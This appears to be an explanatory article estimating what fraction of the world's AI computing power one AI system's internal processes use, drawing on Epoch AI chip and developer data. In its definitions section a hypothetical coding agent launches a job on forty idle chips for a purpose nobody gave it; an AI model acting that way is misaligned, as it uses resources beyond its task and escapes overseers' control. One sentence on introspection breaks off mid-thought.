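# Estimating the Share of the World's Computing Power Used by One AI System's Internal Processes

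## The question, its possible readings and the units

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in data centres. Developers use the word "compute" for both the capacity of these chips and the work they do. People ask chatbots what fraction of the world's computing power goes to their internal processes, which is a reasonable question because the world's stock of such chips is limited. A percentage can be right or wrong only once the person asking has settled whose compute counts, what "internal" covers and which date the answer is for.

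A developer's share of computing power depends on whether rented chips are counted under the developer that uses them or the cloud company that rents them out. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts rented chips under the developer. Epoch AI's other data counts them under the cloud company, which would give Anthropic and OpenAI a share close to zero even though they are among the world's heaviest users of AI chips. Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers, and it is debatable whether that work belongs to the developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), this decision may move the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

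The date matters because everything is growing, and at different speeds. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and at less than that a year before. ("Operational" means installed and available for use. "AI compute" leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, which is another choice about what to count.)

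### Three meanings of "internal"

On the broadest reading, everything a system does is an internal process. The **total share** is the fraction of world compute used to develop and run one AI system, for any purpose. OpenAI's 10 to 15% gives a sense of scale, but it covers all of the company's models and experiments, so any one model's total share must be smaller.

The **internal share** is the fraction of world compute that the system uses on work its users do not see. The clearest example is hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The model writes these steps in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and produce. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, includes a sample response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 (86%) are hidden reasoning. The programmer pays for those tokens and sees how many there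 were, but not the raw text. This sample is an illustration, not an average, and OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The internal share also includes compute used by copies of a model that write code or run experiments inside the company, which would not appear on any customer's bill.

The **unassigned share** is the fraction of world compute that the system uses for purposes no person gave it. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to speed up a slow set of tests. The agent does so, but also starts a job on forty idle chips for a purpose nobody gave it. The work of those forty chips is unassigned. The unassigned share excludes hidden reasoning about a user's question and time wasted on a bad approach to an assigned task, because a person set the purpose in both cases.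 Someone who asks the question out of worry about AI probably means the unassigned share, while someone curious about electricity bills probably means the total share. The two answers could differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Chips, operations and utilisation

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Developers use these chips mainly for training and inference, and also for smaller research experiments. Training uses large volumes of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply.

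The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to store decimals. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes "assignment", which means storing a value. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviations are easy to confuse, because "FLOPs" with a small s usually means a number of operations and "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second.

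Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026) likens compute to the horsepower of a car engine. This is a good comparison for capacity, which is measured in FLOP/s, the rate at which a chip can perform operations. The work a chip has actually done is measured as a count of FLOP, which is more like the distance a car has driven.

Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. (An 8-bit number has eight binary digits; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.) One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

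A weakness of H100e as a unit is that it measures only peak arithmetic, while inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long tasks with tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore differ a good deal in how much AI they can run.

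No chip works at its peak all day. Utilisation is the useful operations a chip performs divided by the most it could perform in the same time. For training, engineers usually calculate model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens processed per second} \times \text{FLOP needed per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}$$

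The numerator of MFU counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. If a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, its MFU falls, but its activity reading may stay high. High activity readings across a data centre are therefore poor evidence of how much computation took place.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training, but many teams fall short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives medians of about 19 to 21% for training Turkish legal models on H100s.

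A small example puts the units together. Let 1,000 H100s train a model for one day at 40% utilisation. *Mecellem Models* takes the chip's 16-bit peak, 989 trillion FLOP/s, as the base for its utilisation figures, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

$$1{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400 \times 0.40 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At Beam's 21% utilisation, the same chips would do about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP in a day, though their capacity would still be 1,000 H100e. Utilisation also depends on the choice of peak. The day's work of 3.4 × 10²² FLOP would be only 20% utilisation if measured against the 8-bit peak that underlies H100e.

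A developer's share of the world's computing capacity can differ from its share of the work done. If a developer has 10% of the capacity and runs its chips at 40% utilization while everyone else runs theirs at 20%, it does about 18% of the work. Epoch AI's figures are shares of capacity. When Epoch describes a developer as "using" chips, it means that the chips are available to the developer, and it does not model their utilization.

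### The share as a product of three fractions

Nobody outside a company can observe a system's internal compute directly, but it is possible to approach it in steps:

$$\text{internal share} = \frac{\text{developer's compute}}{\text{world compute}} \times \frac{\text{system's compute}}{\text{developer's compute}} \times \frac{\text{internal compute}}{\text{system's compute}}$$

The middle terms cancel, leaving internal compute over world compute, which is the definition. Writing out the fractions is useful because each requires different evidence. Chip sales, power capacity and cloud bills are evidence for the developer's share of world compute. Evidence of how the developer divides its chips among models, and how each model's work splits between what users see and what they don't, has to come from the company's own records. Leaving off the last fraction gives the total share, and replacing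 internal compute with unassigned compute gives the unassigned share.

Dean (2025) used much the same method in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean expected each of the two or three largest AI companies to have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, and a leading company to use about 6% of its own compute to run about a million copies of its AI as researchers. Multiplying the two percentages gives those copies around 1% of the world's AI compute. These numbers are an April 2025 forecast about a hypothetical company, and the 6% combines the system's share and the internal share into one guess.

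The cancelling works only if "developer's compute" means the same thing in both fractions. If an estimator excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models when calculating OpenAI's share of the world's compute, but includes them when dividing OpenAI's compute among its models, the terms don't cancel. The numerator and denominator within each fraction must also be measured on the same basis. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100e, is 8.5% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then, but 14% of the world's running total if slow installation meant that only 12 million were running. Since OpenAI's figure is for running chips, the world's should be too.

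Errors in the three fractions also multiply. If each could be off by a factor of two, their product could be off by a factor of eight, though all three are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

### Why the system cannot supply the number

The chatbot can't directly observe its share of the world's computing power, because nothing it receives contains that figure. A language model works from its context window, the text (and sometimes images) that it can refer to while it writes, including the conversation, the developer's instructions and the results of any tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. Power draw, chip counts and the number of other conversations in progress are not in the context window unless somebody puts them there.

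An AI system usually doesn't receive even a count of its own tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each response includes a usage record for the programmer who sent the request. Only two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically get running updates on how much of their context window remains, which Anthropic's software inserts as a line of text.

Language models have also done poorly at estimating a simpler quantity, the time their own tasks take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two smaller open models had more accurate medians, but their estimates had no significant correlation with the real times. Estimates made afterwards were also poor. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for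 tasks that had taken 8 and, in longer jobs with tools, 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. Newer models may guess better, but the cause is missing information rather than a lack of intelligence. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one, and the text available to the model is identical in both cases.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model given its own generation speed could in theory work out how long it had been writing from the number of tokens. By the same logic, a model given its size could estimate the FLOP behind one answer. That estimate would cover only one answer from one copy, while a share of world compute also depends on every other copy running at that moment, on past training runs, and on chips in other companies' buildings.

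Could a model inspect itself instead? Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works, and asking whether it noticed anything. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reviewing this and other lines of research on self-knowledge, calls the results mixed and any such ability narrow and unreliable. I would expect better introspection to make no difference here anyway, since

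## How much computing power the world has

By the middle of 2026, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined peak speed of roughly 33 million H100s. This figure is a starting point for the denominator of the internal share, and it is the product of two Epoch AI results. The quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to about 12.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by mid-2025. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months.

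Older totals that still circulate differ mostly because of their dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, when its Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. By May, Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published between those two estimates, gave 17.1 million. The report's growth rate and Nvidia share match Epoch AI's January data, so its total is probably not an independent count.

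Press reports sometimes drop the word "equivalent". For instance, Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* at one point describes 17.1 million H100e as 17.1 million GPUs. The number of chips can be very different from the number of H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 436,000 B200 chips in the second quarter of 2025, which count as 1.1 million H100e. A hundred thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips count as only about 35,000 H100e.

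The growth rate also depends on the period measured. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold a year. For the period since 2024, Epoch AI now gives about 2.5-fold a year, so new capacity doubles every nine months.

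The newer rate gives a rough check on the 33 million. The vendor figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 added nearly 13 million to the 20 million already sold, again giving 33 million. The inputs probably all go back to Epoch AI's data, so this tests only whether they are consistent. At the same pace, the total would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

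### From company accounts to chip counts

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each vendor.

For Nvidia, the largest, they take the company's reported revenue from computing hardware, split it among chip types, mostly based on what executives tell investors, and divide each part by an average price. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, about $23.3 billion of B300 sales at $43,000 each comes to 541,000 chips. A B300 has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100e.

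Nvidia has also disclosed enough to test the method. It said that through October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200, excluding sales to China) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Converted to H100e, the estimates are about 7% below Nvidia's rounded numbers, which is a good result for a calculation from revenue and reported prices.

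Google doesn't report how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that does report its AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of that revenue at roughly $12 billion for 2025. It then works out a price per chip from the cost of manufacture and Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at around 60%. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so Google pays about $12,000. To convert the chip to H100e, Epoch AI divides its peak of about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion:

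$$\frac{4{,}600}{1{,}979} \approx 2.3\ \text{H100e per TPUv7}$$

Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 51,000 of these chips in the third quarter of 2025, which adds roughly 119,000 H100e to the world total.

Amazon's Trainium chips have been harder to count. You et al. used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large data centres held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, and estimated a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's newer documentation. Some of the gap could be chips that Amazon had received but not installed. Even if the whole gap was error, it would be about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total at that date. The same correction would lower the mid-2026 figure of 33 million by about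 a million.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei estimate, and they disagree widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate is close to the higher number but is still only 530,000 H100e. The disagreement therefore has very little effect on estimates of the world's computing power, though it greatly affects estimates of China's.

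In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound. The estimate of the world total should be somewhat more certain than the estimate for any one chip, because errors in different directions partly cancel. But an error in the average price of Nvidia's chips would not cancel, since Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't reliably indicate who uses the compute, because cloud companies rent out much of what they own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

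### From chips sold to chips running

A chip can't be used as soon as its maker books the sale. Often a server manufacturer first buys it and builds it into a machine, which a cloud company then has to install in a building with enough power and cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, but neither figure includes the time between sale and delivery. Epoch AI models the full delay from sale to operation as half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

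The compute running today is therefore roughly the compute that chipmakers had sold by some earlier date. If total sales to date grow by a factor of *g* each year and the lag is *L* years, then:

$$\text{operational compute} \approx \text{compute sold to date} \times g^{-L}$$

With *g* = 3, roughly the growth in 2025, a lag of one quarter leaves 76% of the compute in operation, and two quarters leaves 58%. Epoch AI gets similar results from its quarterly figures. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The lag has such a large effect because much of the AI compute ever sold is only a few months old. If the stock had been growing at 10% a year, the same lags would have removed only 2% and 5%.

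Of the 33 million sold by mid-2026, about 26 million would be running with a one-quarter lag, and about 20 million with a two-quarter lag. If sales kept growing at the recent pace, the range for the end of 2026 is 33 to 42 million running. I would use the one-quarter figure as the central estimate, because it matches Epoch AI's median, and the two-quarter figure as a lower bound.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that wear out or become too slow to be worth the electricity, but this matters much less. The chips in its January data sold before 2024 add up to only 1.6 million H100e, about 5% of the mid-2026 total. Scrapping them all would change the answer less than adding one month of lag would.

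### AI chips or all computers

Epoch AI counts chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out self-driving car chips and gaming cards, although some people run AI models on gaming cards. It also assumes zero sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia chip for data centres, because little information is available. Nvidia's revenue includes L40 sales, so this assumption slightly inflates the H100 estimate.

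Chips that other companies design for themselves are a more serious gap. Meta spent close to $1 billion with Broadcom in 2024, much of it presumably on its own processors. The bank HSBC expected Google to provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, which leaves about a fifth for other customers. Smaller makers with no public sales record are also missing from the world total. Smuggled Nvidia chips are mostly included because Nvidia sold them to somebody, though their location is unknown.

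All these omissions make the true stock larger than the estimate, so any one system's share is smaller. Epoch AI believes the five designers it covers account for the large majority of AI compute, so the effect is probably modest.

Counting every computer in the world could change the share much more. There seems to be no current estimate of general-purpose computing that is comparable to Epoch AI's data, but a rough calculation shows what is at stake. The AI chips sold by mid-2026 can perform about 6.5 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at their peak. Suppose people also have eight billion phones and personal computers in use:

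| Assumed average speed per device (operations per second) | Added capacity (operations per second) | A 10% share of AI compute becomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10²² | 8.9% |
| 10 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 4.5% |

The number of devices and both speeds are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out ordinary servers and games consoles. Still, it suggests that counting all computers instead of only AI chips might lower the share only slightly or might cut it by more than half. AI chips are the better denominator for most purposes, because a large model needs fast memory and fast connections between chips, neither of which a billion phones can provide.

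The estimate should also include the CPUs in AI servers, which are general-purpose processors that direct each server's work. When an AI agent runs a program or searches a set of files, much of the work happens on a CPU. Quartz (2026) reports that AMD used to see one CPU for every four to eight GPUs in chatbot systems, and that agents are pushing the ratio towards one to one. A share based on AI chips alone will therefore miss some of an agent's internal work, and the omission is likely to grow.

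### Shares of capacity, work, electricity and spending

A fleet's share of the world's capacity can differ from its shares of electricity and spending, as well as from its share of the work done. Imagine a world with only two fleets, one of a million Google TPU v6e chips and one of a million Nvidia B200s. The speeds, power ratings and prices below come from Epoch AI's data, and the utilisation rates are invented:

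| Measure | TPU v6e fleet | B200 fleet | TPU fleet's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of chips | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| Peak capacity | 0.93 million H100e | 2.53 million H100e | 27% |
| Maximum chip power | 380 MW | 1,200 MW | 24% |
| Cost of the chips | $4.1 billion | $37 billion | 10% |
| Work done at 40% and 20% utilisation | 0.37 million H100e | 0.51 million H100e | 42% |

The TPU fleet accounts for 10% of the spending and 42% of the computing work. Much of the difference in cost arises because Google pays Broadcom for chips it designed itself, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's full profit margin. Estimating a developer's compute from its spending therefore requires knowing which chips it paid for.

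Real utilisation across whole fleets is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that chips deployed for inference in China run at 40 to 70% of capacity, but that only 10 to 30% of the country's installed fleet is operating at a given moment. The second range is lower because some chips are in reserve, in transit or between training runs. Both ranges are based on conversations and common opinion in the industry, and they may not hold outside China.

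Capacity also depends on the task. According to the Russian technology report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for running AI agents, because they have more and faster memory. The 73% figure comes from Epoch AI's model of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300, a Blackwell system, reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI's model predicted.

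Calculating a share of work also requires specifying a period, while a share of capacity can be calculated for a single date. If operational compute triples steadily over a year, its average for the year is about 61% of its year-end level. Dividing the compute used by a training run in the spring by the world's capacity in December would therefore understate the run's share.

People comparing electricity use often make the mistake of setting the power of a whole data centre against that of chips alone. The AI Index put the power of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, with 11.8 going to chips and the rest to cooling, networking and other equipment. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 6% of the total or 16% of the chips' power. Neither percentage is OpenAI's true share, because its figure most likely covers servers and networking but not cooling.

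## How much of it one AI developer uses

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity year by year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gave the figures in gigawatts, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model, released in September 2026, to estimate how many chips that much power could run. From weaker evidence, Epoch AI also estimates the compute of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok, now part of SpaceX). All five estimates are for the end of 2025.

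### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), disclosed figures of 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar did not say whether these were for equipment power or whole-building power, which includes cooling.

Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that the 1.9 GW figure refers to equipment power. If it refers to total building power instead, it has to be divided by the ratio of total power to equipment power, which Epoch AI puts between 1.1 and 1.7. At the top of that range, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI prefers the first reading because the industry usually quotes equipment power and because the second gives a surprisingly low result. After also allowing for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own count, its median estimate for equipment power is 1,950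 megawatts (MW).

The next input is the power each chip needs. An H100 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e using H100s or 1,210 H100e using GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would have run 1.3 million H100e if its whole fleet had been H100s, or 2.4 million if it had been all GB200s.

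OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, shifted by a few months for installation. It also assumes that older chips stayed in use, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell:

$$\frac{1.48 \times 1 + 1 \times 2.53\ \text{H100e}}{1.48 \times 1{,}453 + 1 \times 2{,}090\ \text{watts}} \approx 945\ \text{H100e per MW}$$

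Multiplying by 1,950 MW gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100 chips that do less work per watt. The model draws each uncertain input at random from its range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results. For OpenAI, the middle 90% runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The assumption about chip mix is the most open to challenge. A customer as large as OpenAI might get new chips earlier than the average buyer, in which case the true figure is higher. Assuming that OpenAI uses only Nvidia chips was reasonable for 2025 but is becoming less so. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD capacity under a six-year deal. That is almost a quarter of the power capacity of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

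### A check from spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals for a second estimate that needs no information about power. Because spending rose throughout 2025, the annual rate by December was higher than the year's total, at about $24.4 billion if growth was steady.

Dividing by the price of renting one H100e for a year turns this into a quantity of chips. Epoch AI's median is 1.64 million H100e, which corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour:

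$$\frac{24.4 \times 10^9\ \text{dollars per year}}{1.70\ \text{dollars per hour} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours per year}} \approx 1.64 \times 10^6\ \text{H100e}$$

That price is plausible. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis found three-year rentals at roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, and shorter contracts usually cost more.

The agreement between 1.74 and 1.64 million is evidence that both estimates are roughly right, because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. The power estimate depends on Epoch AI's figure for watts per chip and the spending estimate on its figure for rental prices, so a mistake in one figure would not affect the other estimate. Both estimates could be far from the truth and still agree only if two mostly unrelated errors matched in size and direction.

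Still, a gap of only 6% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The spending method has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, so some of the closeness is luck. The gap was much larger for the end of 2024, when the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. The methods are also not fully independent. In its earlier article on frontier labs, Epoch AI said it read OpenAI's gigawatts as equipment power partly because that fitted the spending estimate better, so the agreement between the methods gives that assumption little support. The comparison makes an error of a factor of two unlikely, but it can't rule out an error of 20%.

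### A rival's figure for Anthropic

Anthropic has not published a comparable power figure, so Epoch AI relies on one from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (Kim) describes a memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW for 2025. OpenAI had a motive to choose a low number because it was trying to persuade investors that it was well ahead. *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) reports that Anthropic responded by pointing to a new deal with Broadcom and Google. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

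It then estimates that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per MW, and the rest to Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide 977. The average is 865 H100e per MW, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. The exact mix has little effect on this total, because raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

Physical evidence supports a figure of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi may have added another 200,000. Anthropic was also renting many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

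The spending check works less well for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo's figure for its power was 74% of OpenAI's. The same calculation used for OpenAI, at the same price of $1.70, gives only about 720,000 H100e for Anthropic.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing explains a little of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2025 at $2.33 billion. If the $6.8 billion for the full year covers the same costs, Anthropic spent almost twice as much in the second half, and by December was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year. This raises the estimate to about 820,000 H100e. The estimate would reach 1.19 million at a price of about $1.17 an hour, which is possible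 for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's total is therefore less certain than OpenAI's, and the spending evidence suggests it could be below Epoch AI's median.

### Google DeepMind and its parent's fleet

For Google DeepMind, the difficulty is in dividing up a fleet whose overall size is fairly well known. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, with a median total of 4.98 million. It takes 69% of these to have been running, and 46% of the running chips to have been working for DeepMind, including chips that served its Gemini models to users:

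$$4.98\ \text{million} \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58\ \text{million H100e}$$

The estimate that DeepMind accounts for 46% of Google's machine-learning compute is mostly guesswork. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of that compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, though it is unclear whether this meant power, money or computing capacity. Google has not disclosed DeepMind's share of either half, so Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%.

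Epoch AI has some reasons for its choices. Google Cloud's half includes most business use of Gemini. That use probably took less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic's inference fleet was likely smaller than that, and both Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to have larger business sales than Google. For the other half, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 under a heading that it says mainly covers shared AI research, compared with about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development. DeepMind gets its chips more cheaply, so its research fleet could have been as large as OpenAI's. But Google also needs chips for advertising, search, maps and translation, and its advertising business is about as large as Meta's.

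SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of all Google's computing capacity. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could easily bring DeepMind's share above half. With Google Cloud using the other half, nothing would be left for Google's other products. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or they measure different things.

The ranges in Epoch AI's model show how much each step contributes to the uncertainty. The upper bound is 1.4 times the lower bound for the fleet Google owned, 1.6 times for the fraction running, and 2.1 times for DeepMind's allocation. If the three errors are independent, the allocation accounts for about 60% of the variance in the result (on a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplied quantities). A statement from Google about how it divides its chips would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than better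 counts of them.

Meta presents the same problem. It owned about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of this capacity was running and that 52% of the running capacity belonged to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta used the rest to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The evidence for the 52% includes offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range for that share "vibe-sy". With a small allowance for rented chips, the median estimate for the lab is just under 1.0 million H100e.

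SpaceXAI's computing power is much easier to estimate. Most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and company statements and satellite images give a running total of about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds an allowance for rented chips and for the possibility that part of another phase had opened by December. Its methodology page gives 635,000 and its announcement 615,000, a difference well within the interval.

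### Shares of the world's running compute

Dividing Epoch AI's medians by the world's running total at the end of 2025, 16 million H100e with a one-quarter installation delay or 12 million with two, gives:

| Developer | H100e in millions (90% interval) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 9.9% | 13.2% |
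| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| All five | 6.1 | 38% | 51% |

The last column is too high for most of these developers, because a longer delay also reduces the number of chips they had running. DeepMind is the clearest case. Google owned about a quarter of all the AI compute sold, and 46% of a quarter is 11.5%. If Google installs chips about as fast as everyone else, the delay cancels out and DeepMind's share stays near 11% in both scenarios.

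The delay partly cancels out for OpenAI too. A longer delay means that fewer of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells, though it doesn't change the company's power figure. Epoch AI finds that the delay can lower the OpenAI estimate by up to about 17%. With a two-quarter delay, OpenAI would have had about 1.45 million H100e, or 12% of 12 million.

The central estimate of OpenAI's share is 11 or 12%, whichever delay is right. The uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet matters more, because the 90% interval for that alone runs from 8 to 14% of a 16 million total. SpaceXAI's figure is not corrected for a delay, because Epoch AI counted chips that were already running.

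With these adjustments, the five developers together had roughly 45% of the world's running AI compute in the two-quarter scenario and 38% or slightly more in the other. This supports Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that they probably had less than half. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies, openly available models, and image, video and scientific models.

### Which chips belong to a developer

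Counting chips by the developer that uses them fits a question about an AI system, and counting by owner is becoming harder. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic is moving from cloud services towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, including about $161 billion of equipment leases related to Broadcom. Counting by user avoids having to decide whether a chip on a five-year lease belongs to Anthropic or to the company that leases it out.

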